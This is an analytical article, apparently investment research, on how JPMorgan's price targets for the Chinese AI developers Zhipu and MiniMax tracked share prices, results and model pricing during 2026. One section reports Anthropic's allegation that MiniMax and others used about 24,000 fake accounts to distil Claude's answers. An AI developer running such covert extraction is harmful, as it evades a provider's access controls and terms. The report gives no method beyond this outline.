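Goldman's estimate starts from about 35 billion yuan in 2026 and implies 25-fold growth. 财闻's *小摩：予中国AI价值链行业建设性看法，首选阿里、腾讯及智谱* (2026) reports a similar forecast from JPMorgan in September, with revenue from Chinese models and applications growing about 27-fold over the same period. If either forecast is right, Zhipu could grow at the rate JPMorgan forecast for it in February by roughly keeping its market share.

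### Why a large market does not guarantee profit

If the $1.4 trillion includes chips and data centres, part of the market is a cost to Zhipu and MiniMax, which buy computing power. When a chip shortage raises spending on hardware, the market grows and their margins shrink. JPMorgan raised its estimate of worldwide AI capital spending through 2030 from $5.1 trillion to $5.5 trillion in its mid-2026 outlook, according to Fortune (2026).

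Growth in use can also bring in less money than it appears to. JPMorgan expected Chinese token use to grow about 60-fold between 2026 and 2030. If revenue from models and applications grows 27-fold, then revenue per token falls by about 55%. A developer can profit from this only if its cost of serving each token falls faster. (Some of the revenue comes from applications that do not charge by the token, so this is a rough guide to prices.)

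How much of the gain developers keep depends on competition. Lichtenberg reported that OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model by 80% in 2025 after a Google model overtook it in user rankings. Demand for AI was rising quickly, but customers got most of the benefit of the cut. JPMorgan's analysts expected OpenAI to have revenue of $174 billion in 2030, about a quarter of its addressable market, but they described its technical lead as an "increasingly fragile moat".

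In its first report on MiniMax, two weeks after JPMorgan's, Goldman rated the shares neutral and valued the company by adding up its expected future cash flows. The valuation depends heavily on market share, and the three cases in Wallstreetcn's *Goldman Sachs initiates coverage on MiniMax* (2026) differ mainly in MiniMax's share of worldwide revenue from model subscriptions and APIs in 2030.

| MiniMax's market share in 2030 | Value per share |
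|---|---|
| 1.2% | HK$380 |
| 2.5% | HK$1,018 |
| 5.0% | HK$1,600 |

The highest market share is about four times the lowest, and the highest value is also about four times the lowest. An investor could therefore be right about the size of the market and still lose most of the money by misjudging market share by a few percentage points. JPMorgan's HK$700 price target falls between the two lower cases.

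Anthropic's growth is the best argument for the bank's optimism. Its annualized revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12) was $1 billion in December 2024, according to Deep News, and passed $30 billion on 6 April 2026, according to Wallstreetcn's *Soaring 5-8 Times Upon Listing* (2026). That is 30-fold growth in 16 months, whereas JPMorgan forecast in February that Zhipu and MiniMax would grow by similar multiples over four years. OpenAI was on course for about $29 billion in revenue in 2026. Together, Anthropic and OpenAI were bringing in roughly $59 billion a year, only about a fifth more than the $49 billion that Zhipu alone would need in 2030 to meet the August target at a 20% margin.

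JPMorgan warned in April against expecting a repeat of Anthropic's rise. Anthropic had little direct competition while it grew from $1 billion to $5 billion, whereas in China six to eight companies might split the same opportunity.

### How often analysts' price targets come true

Research on American shares suggests investors should treat any price target with caution. Asquith, Mikhail and Au (2005), in *Information Content of Equity Analyst Reports*, studied 1,126 reports that leading analysts wrote between 1997 and 1999. In 54% of cases, the share price reached the target at some point within a year. Most of that period was a boom, which made high targets easier to reach.

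Bradshaw, Brown and Huang (2013) used a much larger sample in *Do Sell-Side Analysts Exhibit Differential Target Price Forecasting Ability?*, with nearly half a million targets from 2000 to 2009. Share prices met 64% of the targets at some point in the following 12 months, but only 38% at the end of that period. Analysts' predicted returns were on average 15 percentage points higher than actual returns.

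If JPMorgan's analysts were as optimistic as that average, the 36% gain they expected for MiniMax would shrink to about 21%. The margin of error is probably wider, because most companies in these studies were better established than Zhipu and MiniMax, and few analysts had to value them on profits four years away. The gap between 64% and 38% also matters because JPMorgan set its Zhipu target for the end of December, and a volatile share can pass its target within days and still finish the year far below it.

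## February to May 2026: share prices pass the targets

Zhipu's shares passed JPMorgan's HK$400 target three days after the bank published it. On 12 February they closed up 29% at HK$402 after the company released its GLM-5 model, according to Lv's *Zhipu's Stock Pops After Chinese AI Startup Upgrades Flagship Model* (2026). The next day they reached HK$492, up about 120% for the week, according to China Daily's *Zhipu's 120% surge in HK highlights China's new AI market favorites* (2026). MiniMax gained about 40% that week. Its shares passed their HK$700 target on 16 February, when they rose 25% in a shortened trading day, according to China Daily's *MiniMax shares surge 25% in HK* (2026).

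The table compares share prices with JPMorgan's targets at the time. The approximate prices are worked out from reported percentage gains and market values.

| Date | Zhipu price | Zhipu target | MiniMax price | MiniMax target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 February | HK$492 (day's high) | HK$400 | About HK$680 | HK$700 |
| 20 February | About HK$725 | HK$400 | About HK$970 | HK$700 |
| 1 April | About HK$915 | HK$800 | About HK$1,050 | HK$1,100 |
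| 19 May | HK$1,030 | HK$950 | HK$742.50 | HK$1,100 |

The shares also fell sharply at times. Zhipu dropped by nearly a quarter on 23 February, to about HK$560, then rose 20% by late the next morning, according to prices from etnet. That week Zhipu was asking for help with a shortage of computing power, as Lv and Zhang reported in *Chinese AI Startups MiniMax, DeepSeek, Moonshot Face Distillation Accusations*. Its shares jumped again by about 20% on both 10 and 18 March.

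### How much of the rise came from JPMorgan

On 10 February, Zhipu rose by as much as 24% and MiniMax by 11%. These moves are the easiest to link to the report. Stock News linked them to it the same day, and the main index of Hong Kong technology shares barely moved that week, so there was no general rise to explain them.

About two-thirds of Zhipu's gain that week came on 12 and 13 February, when investors were responding to GLM-5. Going by the reported percentages, its shares rose from about HK$224 on 6 February to HK$312 on 11 February and peaked at HK$492 on 13 February. The model had just taken first place among open models on the testing site Artificial Analysis, and Zhipu had raised the price of its coding subscription by 30%. The company had also hired advisers for a second listing in Shanghai.

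Zhipu's shares rose three times as much as MiniMax's that week, although JPMorgan gave both companies the same rating on the same day. The price targets could explain some of the difference, because Zhipu's target of HK$400 was nearly 80% above its price on 6 February, while MiniMax's was only 36% above. But each company's shares jumped most after it released a new model. MiniMax released M2.5 on 12 February, and its biggest reported daily rise that month came on the 16th.

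Other developers added to the excitement before the Lunar New Year holiday. Johnston and Incera (2026) list ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 video model and Doubao 2.0 among the month's releases, and investors also expected a new DeepSeek model. Only 3.9% of Zhipu's shares and 5.4% of MiniMax's were free to trade, so buyers were competing for few shares. On 19 March, about 1.4 million Zhipu shares, roughly 8% of those available, had changed hands by the time etnet recorded the price.

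JPMorgan was soon one of many banks recommending the shares. Vishnoi reported in *China defies global 'AI scare trade' as investors chase winners* that Morgan Stanley, Jefferies and UBS had all given MiniMax ratings equivalent to "buy" by 22 February. Billy Leung, an investment strategist at Global X, told Vishnoi that Morgan Stanley's "very aggressive revenue forecasts" had strengthened the enthusiasm. CICC set a target of HK$1,109, or 75 times expected 2027 sales, according to Tiger Brokers' *CICC Initiates Coverage on MINIMAX-WP with "Outperform" Rating and HK$1109 Target Price*. UBS and CICC were not disinterested, because they had sponsored MiniMax's listing six weeks earlier.

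JPMorgan's report probably caused much of the jump on 10 February, but it can't explain a price that more than tripled in two weeks. Many investors were also ignoring half of its argument, which was that Alibaba and Tencent would earn the most from AI in China. In *Chinese AI start-ups surge after holiday in rotation from Big Tech*, Cha described investors moving out of the large technology companies and into Zhipu and MiniMax on 20 February. Leung named Alibaba and Tencent as the companies whose shares people were selling.

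### Anthropic's copying allegation

On 23 February Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, accused MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek of copying Claude's abilities through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Developers often distil their own large models to make smaller, cheaper ones. Anthropic objected because the companies had allegedly used fake accounts to access a service it does not sell in China, and had broken its terms by training competing models on Claude's answers.

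Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, and did not name Zhipu. MiniMax's requests focused on coding and on getting models to use software tools. MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

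Anthropic said it identified MiniMax from technical data attached to the requests, and that the timing of the requests matched MiniMax's public release plans. It did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attribution. Anthropic also competes with these companies, and in the same post it used the allegation to argue for American limits on chip exports.

It is unclear whether MiniMax replied publicly. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, accused Anthropic of hypocrisy, saying it had itself taken programmers' work, according to Tiger Brokers' *Anthropic Accuses Three Chinese AI Firms of "Illegal Distillation"*. China's Ministry of Commerce later answered a similar American accusation about Kimi K3, a Moonshot model released in July. The ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but also argued that distillation was common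 in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

The allegation matters to the case for MiniMax because JPMorgan had treated the company's foreign sales as proof that its technology could compete. A week before the allegation, Ke Yan of DZT Research had praised M2.5 for performing almost as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on several tests. If MiniMax reached that level partly by learning from Claude, it could fall behind once Anthropic blocked its accounts. Anthropic did not say which MiniMax model the requests were for, so this may not apply to M2.5. Deep News does not mention the allegation in its summary of JPMorgan's March report, although the bank discussed the risks of expanding abroad. The allegation does not seem to have deterred investors, since MiniMax's market value reached a new high on 1 April.

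### The results for 2025

MiniMax published its first annual results as a listed company on 2 March, and Zhipu followed on 31 March. The figures below come from MiniMax (2026) and Knowledge Atlas. Analysts' average forecasts come from CnTechPost's *MiniMax reports 159% revenue surge in 1st post-IPO earnings* (2026) and China Daily's *Zhipu gains $14b value after AI fever override loss* (2026).

| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
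|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 724.3 million yuan | $79.0 million |
| Analysts' average forecast | 756 million yuan | $71.4 million |
| Growth | 132% | 159% |
| Gross margin in 2024 | 56.3% | 12.2% |
| Gross margin in 2025 | 41.0% | 25.4% |
| Net loss | 4,718 million yuan | $1,872 million |
| Adjusted net loss | 3,182 million yuan | $250.9 million |
| Adjusted loss per yuan or dollar of revenue | 4.39 yuan | $3.17 |

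JPMorgan's forecasts for 2025 are not public, so the averages are the closest measure of what banks expected. MiniMax beat its average by 11%, while Zhipu missed by 4%. MiniMax also finished the year well, with fourth-quarter revenue of about $25.6 million and a gross margin of around 30%, calculated by subtracting its nine-month figures from its full-year results.

Zhipu's net loss was much larger than the 3.76 billion yuan that analysts expected, but the gap may be due to accounting. The loss included 937 million yuan of the non-cash charges that ended with the listing, and would have been 3.78 billion yuan without them. Zhipu's adjusted loss also excludes 558 million yuan of shares given to staff, up from 24 million in 2024.

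The fall in Zhipu's gross margin was a more serious problem. Low-margin cloud services were growing fastest, and the company was spending more on installing models for on-premise customers. Dolphin Research's *Zhipu* (2026) noted an old worry that those customers might not renew. It also called the second half of the year "subdued" compared with the rise in the share price, though revenue in that half roughly doubled from a year earlier.

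Investors cared more about 2026. Zhipu said its API business had reached annualized revenue of $250 million by the end of March, more than twice its total revenue for 2025. Its later accounts show cloud revenue averaging about $20 million a month over the first half of 2026, which is consistent with that figure and suggests it wasn't inflated by a brief surge in sales. Yan put MiniMax's annualized revenue at over $150 million in February, according to The Star's *What Zhipu and MiniMax's first post-IPO earnings say* (2026).

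Zhipu's shares rose 32% on 1 April, the day after it reported its results, and its market value reached HK$408 billion, above Baidu's. MiniMax's shares rose 14%, taking its market value to HK$332 billion. The Star attributes both rises to the companies' earnings, but MiniMax had reported a month earlier, so its investors were presumably reacting to Zhipu's results.

### JPMorgan's higher targets

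By 27 March JPMorgan had raised its targets to HK$800 for Zhipu and HK$1,100 for MiniMax, increases of 100% and 57% in under seven weeks. One new reason was that Zhipu had raised its API prices by 83% since the end of 2025 and customers were still buying more than it could easily supply. Another was that OpenClaw, a free program that lets people run AI agents on their own computers, had spread quickly and was using far more tokens than ordinary chat. JPMorgan now expected prices and usage to rise for the best models, and prices to fall for merely adequate ones.

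These are good reasons to raise a forecast, but the public summary of the March report doesn't give the size of the increase. The bank still expected both companies to become profitable in 2029. Since it valued them on their 2030 earnings, it could double Zhipu's target only by doubling its forecast of those earnings or by making another part of the calculation more favorable.

In April, after Zhipu's results, JPMorgan raised its revenue forecasts for each year from 2026 to 2030 by between 46% and 78%, according to GMT8 Press' *JP Morgan*, but raised the target by only 19%, to HK$950. If nothing else had changed, even the smallest of those increases would have taken the target to about HK$1,170, so the analysts must have made some other assumption less favourable, such as the profit margin or the price-earnings ratio. They may have raised the target by more than their forecasts in March,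 after the shares soared, and partly closed the gap in April.

There is a clearer case of a target following the price at another broker. GTHT began covering MiniMax with a target of HK$620 when the shares already traded at about HK$771, according to Tiger Brokers' *MINIMAX-WP Shares Surge Over 14% to Record High*. It soon raised the target to HK$1,012, or 186 times expected 2026 sales, while making only "minor adjustments" to its revenue forecasts, as Tiger Brokers' *GTHT Securities Maintains "Overweight" Rating on MINIMAX-WP* reported. If the forecasts barely changed, nearly all of the 63% increase came from a higher multiple. (The translated article gives the 2026 forecast as $2.2 billion, but the target only makes sense with $220 million.)

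Zhipu's shares reached HK$999 in April after the company released GLM-5.1, according to Stockopedia's *China AI startup Zhipu peaks on latest AI model enhancement*, but JPMorgan kept its HK$950 target into May. On 23 April, with the shares at HK$1,001, that target implied a 5% fall, yet JPMorgan still had its top rating on the company. The rating could still make sense as a judgement relative to other stocks, but a client who needed the share price to rise would have learned little from it.

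The analysis changed in March, but nothing public shows that it changed enough to justify doubling Zhipu's value. The rise in the share price probably also influenced the new target.

### At 400 times revenue

In late March Jose Maria Macedo, founder of the research firm Delphi Digital, said Zhipu and MiniMax were trading at about 400 times revenue, a far higher multiple than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. On 1 April, Zhipu's market value was roughly 500 times its 2025 revenue, and MiniMax's was roughly 540 times. Anthropic had raised money in February at a valuation of about 27 times its annualized revenue.

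Using last year's revenue makes companies growing this fast look more expensive, but even on the latest annualized figures, Zhipu was worth around 210 times its API revenue and MiniMax around 280 times its total revenue. A company valued at 400 times revenue would need to increase its revenue 15-fold to reach Anthropic's multiple at the same share price. At the growth rates JPMorgan forecast in February, that would take a little over three years, with no gain for shareholders.

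Macedo thought investors were paying a premium because they had few other ways to buy shares in a Chinese model developer, and that the premium would shrink as more companies listed. Vey-Sern Ling of the Swiss bank Union Bancaire Privée had made a similar point in February, attributing small investors' interest to the companies being among the first of their kind to list. He warned that it was still very uncertain how many customers they would win and how much those customers would pay. In June, The Bamboo Works' *From scarcity to execution* argued that the two companies' financial results had never fully supported their valuations.

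JPMorgan agreed with much of this. In a report of 22 April, summarised by Wallstreetcn, it calculated that investors were already assuming annualized revenue of about $1 billion at Zhipu and $700 million at MiniMax by the end of 2026. To reach $1 billion, Zhipu would have to quadruple its March figure in nine months. The bank thought the scarcity premium would last only another 6 to 12 months, and cited Cambricon, a Chinese AI chip designer. After three competitors listed, Cambricon's shares fell about 2% even though analysts raised the company's earnings forecasts by 26%.

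The bank still advised clients to buy the two shares when they fell, provided several conditions held. It would become more cautious if, for example, the companies lost their lead in coding and agents or developers began cutting API prices again. It was optimistic mainly because demand exceeded the supply of computing power, so the companies could turn waiting customers into revenue as soon as they had more chips.

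### The May rally

On 13 May Zhipu's shares rose about 37% and MiniMax's 18% because Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had joined President Trump's visit to Beijing. Investors hoped the visit would help Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200 chips, Invezz's *China's AI stock rally gets a Jensen Huang boost* reported. Jian Shi Cortesi, a fund manager at GAM, thought Huang's presence raised the odds of Chinese developers getting better chips, but she also said "people are mainly interested in anything related to AI".

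The rally rested on little news. The American government had reportedly approved H200 licences months earlier, but the Chinese authorities were holding back, partly to support domestic chipmakers such as Huawei. Zhipu, whose shares rose twice as much as MiniMax's, was also less likely to buy the chips directly, because it was on the American Entity List when it went public. It could still benefit if the companies that rent it computing power bought more chips. But Alibaba and ByteDance could benefit too, as both had shown interest in very large orders and would use the chips to compete with Zhipu.

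Investors had other reasons to buy that month. Both companies were due to join the Hang Seng Tech Index on 8 June, and Morgan Stanley estimated that funds tracking the index would have to invest $1.25 billion to $1.75 billion. China Merchants Securities had also started covering both with buy ratings.

MiniMax's shares did not hold their gains. On 19 May they fell 7% to HK$742.50, according to AASTOCKS, below their 20 February level and about a third below JPMorgan's target. Zhipu's shares fell 9% that day but were still above their target. JPMorgan kept its overweight ratings on both companies but warned that DeepSeek's new low-cost service put pressure on MiniMax in particular. It said MiniMax's next model would have to complete tasks in fewer attempts than DeepSeek's, and at a lower total cost.

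## June to August 2026: JPMorgan separates Zhipu from MiniMax

MiniMax released M3 on 1 June at about twice the price of its predecessor, M2.7. A week later it announced a permanent 50% price cut, back to roughly M2.7's price. On 12 June JPMorgan lowered MiniMax from overweight to neutral and cut its price target from HK$1,100 to HK$400. The bank kept Zhipu at overweight and raised its price target from HK$950 to HK$1,400. Zhipu had doubled its API prices since the start of the year, and its customers' usage was still growing.

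According to 卜, the analysts wrote that the two companies had run the same experiment with opposite results. (卜's introduction once uses the Chinese nickname for Morgan Stanley, but the rest of the article names JPMorgan, and so does 信報's *大行報告丨摩通降稀宇科技評級 大降目標價逾60%*, from a Hong Kong newspaper.)

### Judging a model by its price

Computing power was scarce, and developers could not supply as much AI as customers wanted. The analysts reasoned that a company that can sell everything it produces has no reason to charge less. When MiniMax cut its price, they concluded that customers had refused to pay the original price, and that M3 therefore was not enough of an improvement to justify it.

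JPMorgan's analysts trusted prices more than benchmark scores because a developer can tune a model to do well on a known test. A list price is public, and the company that sets it knows its own customers best. The analysts also looked at benchmarks, user votes on LMArena (a website where people compare models' answers), and whether businesses kept using a model in their daily work. MiniMax had not produced the best Chinese model since M2. Zhipu's GLM-5.1 was still near the top of the Chinese models on two coding rankings after Moonshot and DeepSeek had released newer models.

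The argument is weakest where it infers a shortage at MiniMax from a shortage across the industry. JPMorgan itself said MiniMax had some flexibility in obtaining computing power. A company with idle chips can gain by cutting its price, however good its model is. Zhipu had so little capacity in January that it had to limit sales of its coding product. 虎嗅's *智谱股价单日暴跌28.5% 市值蒸发超2000亿港元* (2026), a Chinese analysis, attributes Zhipu's price increases to the shortage. Two equally good models could therefore have produced the same "opposite results" if only one developer had spare chips.

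MiniMax may also have wanted to win customers. JPMorgan raised its forecasts of MiniMax's 2026 and 2027 revenue by 34% to 74% in the same report that criticised the price cut, so it expected the cheaper model to sell well. It was less confident that the sales would last, and lowered its forecasts for 2028 to 2030 by 5% to 21%. It also expected the sales to be much less profitable.

| MiniMax's adjusted net loss | Earlier forecast | Forecast on 12 June |
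|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $309 million | $432 million |
| 2027 | $596 million | $940 million |
| 2028 | $512 million | $972 million |

The new forecasts add $927 million to the losses over three years. They also suggest that the bank considers cheaper inference an unlikely explanation for the price cut, since lower costs would have protected the margin. MiniMax's costs are also unlikely to have halved in the week after the launch.

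A response to DeepSeek is more plausible. DeepSeek had released V4 with a cheap version called Flash and very low charges for repeated text. M3 launched at well over twice the price of V4 Pro, the larger version. If MiniMax cut its price to keep up, the bank was right that it lacked pricing power. That doesn't make M3 a poor model, because a good product can also face a cheaper rival.

The evidence for Zhipu's pricing power is better because it covers months of sales. Zhipu's cloud revenue in the first half of 2026 was about five times that of the previous half-year. Its average API price roughly doubled, so usage must have grown about two and a half times or more, though this is approximate because cloud revenue includes coding subscriptions. 虎嗅 reported that some users had left for cheaper competitors, but their departure did not stop the growth. JPMorgan found the half-year results broadly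 in line with its expectations and raised its revenue forecasts for 2026 and 2027 by 14% and 18%, according to 金融界's *小摩：智谱上半年API业务增长凌厉 升目标价至2,000港元* (2026).

### The blended price

Developers charge different prices for input, output and cached input. Cached input is text the developer's computers have recently processed and can partly reuse, such as a large program that a coding agent sends again at every step. To compare developers, JPMorgan combined the three prices into one. It assumed that customers send ten input tokens for every output token and that 80% of the input is cached:

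Blended price = (10 × (0.2 × input price + 0.8 × cached price) + output price) ÷ 11

Zhipu charged 8 yuan per million tokens for new input, 2 yuan for cached input and 28 yuan for output. With 80% of input cached, the average input price is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 2, or 3.20 yuan per million tokens. Ten million input tokens cost 32 yuan and one million output tokens cost 28 yuan, for a total of 60 yuan, or 5.45 yuan per million tokens.

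| Model | Blended price per million tokens, June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Alibaba, Qwen3.7-Max | About 7.20 yuan |
| Zhipu, GLM-5.1 | 5.45 yuan |
| MiniMax, M3 after the cut | About 1.45 yuan |
| DeepSeek, V4 Pro | About 1.11 yuan |
| DeepSeek, V4 Flash | 0.38 yuan |

Much of the difference comes from the charge for cached text. V4 Pro cost 3 yuan for new input and 6 yuan for output, so its blended price could be 1.11 yuan only if cached input cost about 0.03 yuan. GLM-5.1 was nearly five times as expensive as V4 Pro on the bank's assumptions, but only three times as expensive for a customer who sends new text every time.

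The table also gives a reason to doubt price as a measure of quality. Qwen3.7-Max cost about a third more than GLM-5.1, yet JPMorgan credited Zhipu with repeatedly producing the best Chinese model. The bank could answer that Zhipu had shown growing use at a higher price, and that a high list price proves little if few customers pay it. In that case, the useful evidence is sales, which outsiders see only twice a year.

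JPMorgan thought M3's new price put MiniMax in the part of the market where DeepSeek sets the price. Customers there buy routine text, simple coding help and other work that several models can do well enough. As in March, the bank expected prices to fall for such work and hold up for the strongest models, with MiniMax between the two.

### What the new targets assumed

The new targets valued Zhipu at 57 times its expected 2027 sales and MiniMax at 29 times. MiniMax's target would have been about HK$786 at Zhipu's multiple. JPMorgan based the targets on 2030 profits, so the multiples mostly reflect the future profit margins it expected for each company.

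A lower revenue forecast can't explain most of the cut to MiniMax's target. Lowering the 2030 forecast by the full 21% would only have taken the target from HK$1,100 to about HK$870. The rest must have come from lower margins or a lower price-earnings ratio, and 卜 reports that the price cut led the bank to lower its margin forecasts sharply. The new target therefore depends heavily on one pricing decision made four days before JPMorgan published.

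JPMorgan raised Zhipu's target by 47%, closer to the 26% to 42% increases in its revenue forecasts for the company for 2026 to 2030. According to 中金在线's *中金：维持智谱(02513)“跑赢行业”评级 上调目标价至1250港元* (2026), CICC, which had sponsored Zhipu's listing, raised its target by 39% to HK$1,250, or 67 times expected 2027 sales. It left its forecasts basically unchanged. JPMorgan used a lower multiple but reached a higher target because it expected about a third more revenue in 2027 than CICC did.

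The June summary gives conditions for changing the ratings. MiniMax could return to overweight if it charged a premium for its next main model and held that price for a full quarter, or if it produced the best Chinese model again. Clear revenue from video and other media tools could also justify the upgrade, as could a combination of stable API prices, better customer retention and attractive margins. Zhipu's rating would be at risk if a new DeepSeek model forced it to cut prices steeply, or if customers left because of the higher prices.

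The bank also acknowledged that most customers could easily switch models. Developers often test several and divide their requests between them through a marketplace such as OpenRouter. Zhipu would therefore keep its pricing power only while it stayed ahead.

### The jump on 15 June

Zhipu's shares passed JPMorgan's new target on the morning of Monday 15 June. They had closed at about HK$1,097 on Friday, then rose as much as 48% to HK$1,620 on Monday before falling back to HK$1,404 by noon, according to Chang (2026), in *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source*.

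Chang attributed the rise to Zhipu's Saturday announcement of GLM-5.2, a model that can take in a million tokens at once, and to its plan to publish the weights later that week. 信報 attributed the same rise to JPMorgan's higher target. The Hong Kong broker CMB International had also started covering Zhipu on 12 June, with a buy rating and a target of HK$1,503.90, according to 中金在线's *招银国际：首予智谱(02513)“买入”评级 目标价1503.9港元* (2026).

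US restrictions affecting Anthropic's models added to interest in alternatives. On 17 June a Wallstreetcn headline described Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as offline worldwide. Programmers who lost access would need another model, and Zhipu's coding subscription cost about a tenth as much as Anthropic's premium plans. It is unclear how much investors knew about the restrictions on the Monday morning.

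These events came too close together to separate their effects. JPMorgan's report probably helped, but its target was only 28% above Friday's closing price, so an investor who relied on it had no reason to pay HK$1,620. The cornerstone investors also couldn't sell until July, which left few shares for new buyers.

Zhipu's shares kept rising after the release of GLM-5.2. On 22 June they gained as much as 42% and reached HK$2,980, taking the company's market value above HK$1 trillion ($128 billion), or about 1,200 times its 2025 revenue, according to *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release* (Feng, 2026). GLM-5.2 then ranked second on Code Arena for building web pages, behind Claude Fable 5. Elon Musk had predicted that a Chinese model would match Fable 5 in early 2027, and Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, replied that it "won't take that long".

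JPMorgan raised its target to HK$1,800 the same day. The new target was 14% below the previous close and 40% below the day's peak, but the bank kept its overweight rating.

### GLM-5.2 as a test

The 22 June report called GLM-5.2 a useful test of pricing power. Zhipu had charged less for some uses of GLM-5.1, but it charged everyone the higher rates for GLM-5.2. According to 智通财经, this made GLM-5.2 13% more expensive than the average for GLM-5.1. The higher rates produce 5.45 yuan in the bank's formula, so customers had apparently been paying an average of about 4.80 yuan for GLM-5.1.

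Zhipu had improved the model mainly by training an existing design further. GLM-5.2 still had 744 billion parameters and used 40 billion of them for each token, so it cost about as much to run as GLM-5.1. Most of the price increase would therefore become profit if customers stayed.

By 17 July Chinese media were reporting that Zhipu's annualized revenue had reached $1 billion, compared with $250 million for its API business at the end of March. *智谱暴跌，Kimi只是导火索* (张, 2026) cautions that this was not an official figure. If it was right, Zhipu had reached its year-end goal more than five months early. In August the company kept its prices largely unchanged for GLM-5.3.

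### The July argument about open weights

In a report published by 8 July, JPMorgan accepted that a developer loses some income when it publishes a model. But as 许 explains, the bank also expected open weights to bring a strong model more users than its developer could reach alone. It expected some of those users to later pay for the developer's own API, buy a licence, or use a cloud service that shares its revenue with the developer.

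This could suit Zhipu particularly well because other companies would supply the chips. Amazon's cloud marketplace already listed Zhipu's own paid API for GLM-5.2, which should earn Zhipu money directly. Microsoft's cloud offered the model through another company, Fireworks AI. GLM-5.2's MIT licence lets companies use it commercially without paying, so Zhipu earns from the Microsoft arrangement only if it has a separate agreement, and it is unclear whether it does.

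A weaker model gains less from open weights because customers who can easily try it can also easily compare it with better or cheaper models and leave. JPMorgan described open weights as a "winner takes more" business. It raised its price target for Zhipu from HK$1,800 to HK$2,000 and cut MiniMax's from HK$400 to HK$300, again citing M3's price cut as its main evidence against MiniMax.

The bank's own comparison of companies hosting M3 was more favorable to MiniMax. The hosts all charged similar prices for output, but MiniMax's own service was among the fastest and, like DeepSeek's, could reuse more of its earlier computation. JPMorgan also noted that developers used M3 heavily on OpenRouter, but it questioned whether MiniMax's coding and agent products were good enough to change people's habits.

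The analysts thought Zhipu's share price already reflected about $1 billion in annualized revenue by the end of the year. They called the possible income from open weights "option value", a chance of future profit that they could not yet forecast with confidence. According to 金融界's *智谱获基石股东长期持有表态，摩根大通上调目标价至2000港元* (2026), they did not think the share price fully reflected this chance. The option would be worth much less if another Chinese developer overtook Zhipu.

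### Kimi K3 and the cuts of 21 July

JPMorgan raised Zhipu's price target again on 13 July, to HK$2,400, after the company sold new shares. Demand was close to the limit of what Zhipu could serve, and the bank expected extra computing power to produce more recurring revenue within 12 months, according to 中金在线's *小摩：升智谱(02513)目标价至2,400港元 因收入前景更明朗* (2026).

Three days later Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. It scored higher than GLM-5.2 on Artificial Analysis's overall index and took first place in Arena's web-development ranking. It was also more expensive, at a blended price of $2.30 per million tokens, compared with $1.40 for Qwen 3.7 Max and $0.90 for GLM-5.2, according to The Standard's *Moonshots Kimi K3 debut seen as AIs next DeepSeek Moment*. Moonshot's high price for a leading model fits JPMorgan's theory well, but K3 had replaced Zhipu's model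 as the leader.

On 21 July the bank cut Zhipu's target from HK$2,400 to HK$1,600 and MiniMax's from HK$240 to HK$160. It had lowered the price-earnings ratio it applied to 2030 profits from 30 to 20, according to *Kimi K3发布加剧行业竞争，摩根大通下调智谱、MiniMax目标价* (兰, 2026). This accounts for both cuts exactly, since the ratio and both targets fell by a third. The analysts were no more pessimistic about 2030 profits than before, but they thought investors should pay less for those profits because no Chinese developer could stay ahead for long.

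That is hard to reconcile with the argument from two weeks earlier. A leading developer needs time to turn free users into paying ones, and it may not have enough if the lead changes hands every few weeks. JPMorgan answered that computing power was still scarce, so one company's success did not have to come at another's expense. Even if Zhipu lost first place, it could still sell as much service as its computing power allowed.

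Citi reached a different conclusion on 20 July. It expected customers to use several models at once, which would weaken any single developer's advantage and help companies that host many models. It preferred Alibaba, which has its own chips, cloud and models, and had released the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen 3.8 Max the day before. JPMorgan's own evidence that customers can switch easily supports Citi's view, at least once computing power is no longer scarce.

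### The August test and DeepSeek's price rise

On 16 August JPMorgan stopped treating a low price as a bad sign in itself. According to 董, its analysts instead asked whether a model was on the "Pareto frontier", meaning that no rival offered more ability at the same or a lower price, or the same ability at a lower price.

Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, for example, could both have been on the frontier in July. K3 was stronger but cost two and a half times as much, so some customers could reasonably choose K3 and others GLM-5.2. A model that was weaker than GLM-5.2 and cost more would not be on the frontier, because no customer would have a good reason to buy it.

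Developers can therefore succeed with a very capable model or a very cheap one. JPMorgan preferred the capable ones for three reasons. Models were still improving quickly, so weaker competitors' price cuts did little damage to the leaders. Each large improvement also created new uses, as when coding models went from completing single lines to working on whole programs. And the bank expected competition among cheap models to get harder, so that only developers with truly lower costs could keep their prices down.

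Zhipu had just released GLM-5.3, which used the same base model as GLM-5.2 but was better at coding and agent work. JPMorgan took this as proof that Zhipu could improve its models without another expensive round of pre-training. The bank thought MiniMax's M3 was off the frontier, because models such as K3 and GLM-5.3 were stronger and DeepSeek's were cheaper. The next version, M3.1, would have to be much more capable or much better value to change that.

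DeepSeek gave MiniMax some relief by raising its prices on 17 August. Deep News lists the changes, in yuan per million tokens.

| Model and time of use | Old input price | New input price | Old output price | New output price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Pro, peak hours | 3.00 | 9.00 | 6.00 | 27.00 |
| V4 Flash, peak hours | 1.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 9.00 |
| V4 Flash, off-peak | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 4.50 |

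In August the bank assumed that 90% of input was cached, up from 80% in June, so its blended prices for the two months are not comparable. Zhipu's blended price falls from 5.45 yuan to 4.91 yuan even though its actual prices are unchanged. On the August assumption, V4 Pro costs at least 3.27 yuan at peak hours, even if cached text is free. If MiniMax had kept its June prices, M3 would cost less than 1.45 yuan, which is less than half the peak price of V4 Pro. In June, M3 had been the more expensive of the two. V4 Flash was probably still cheaper than M3 outside peak hours.

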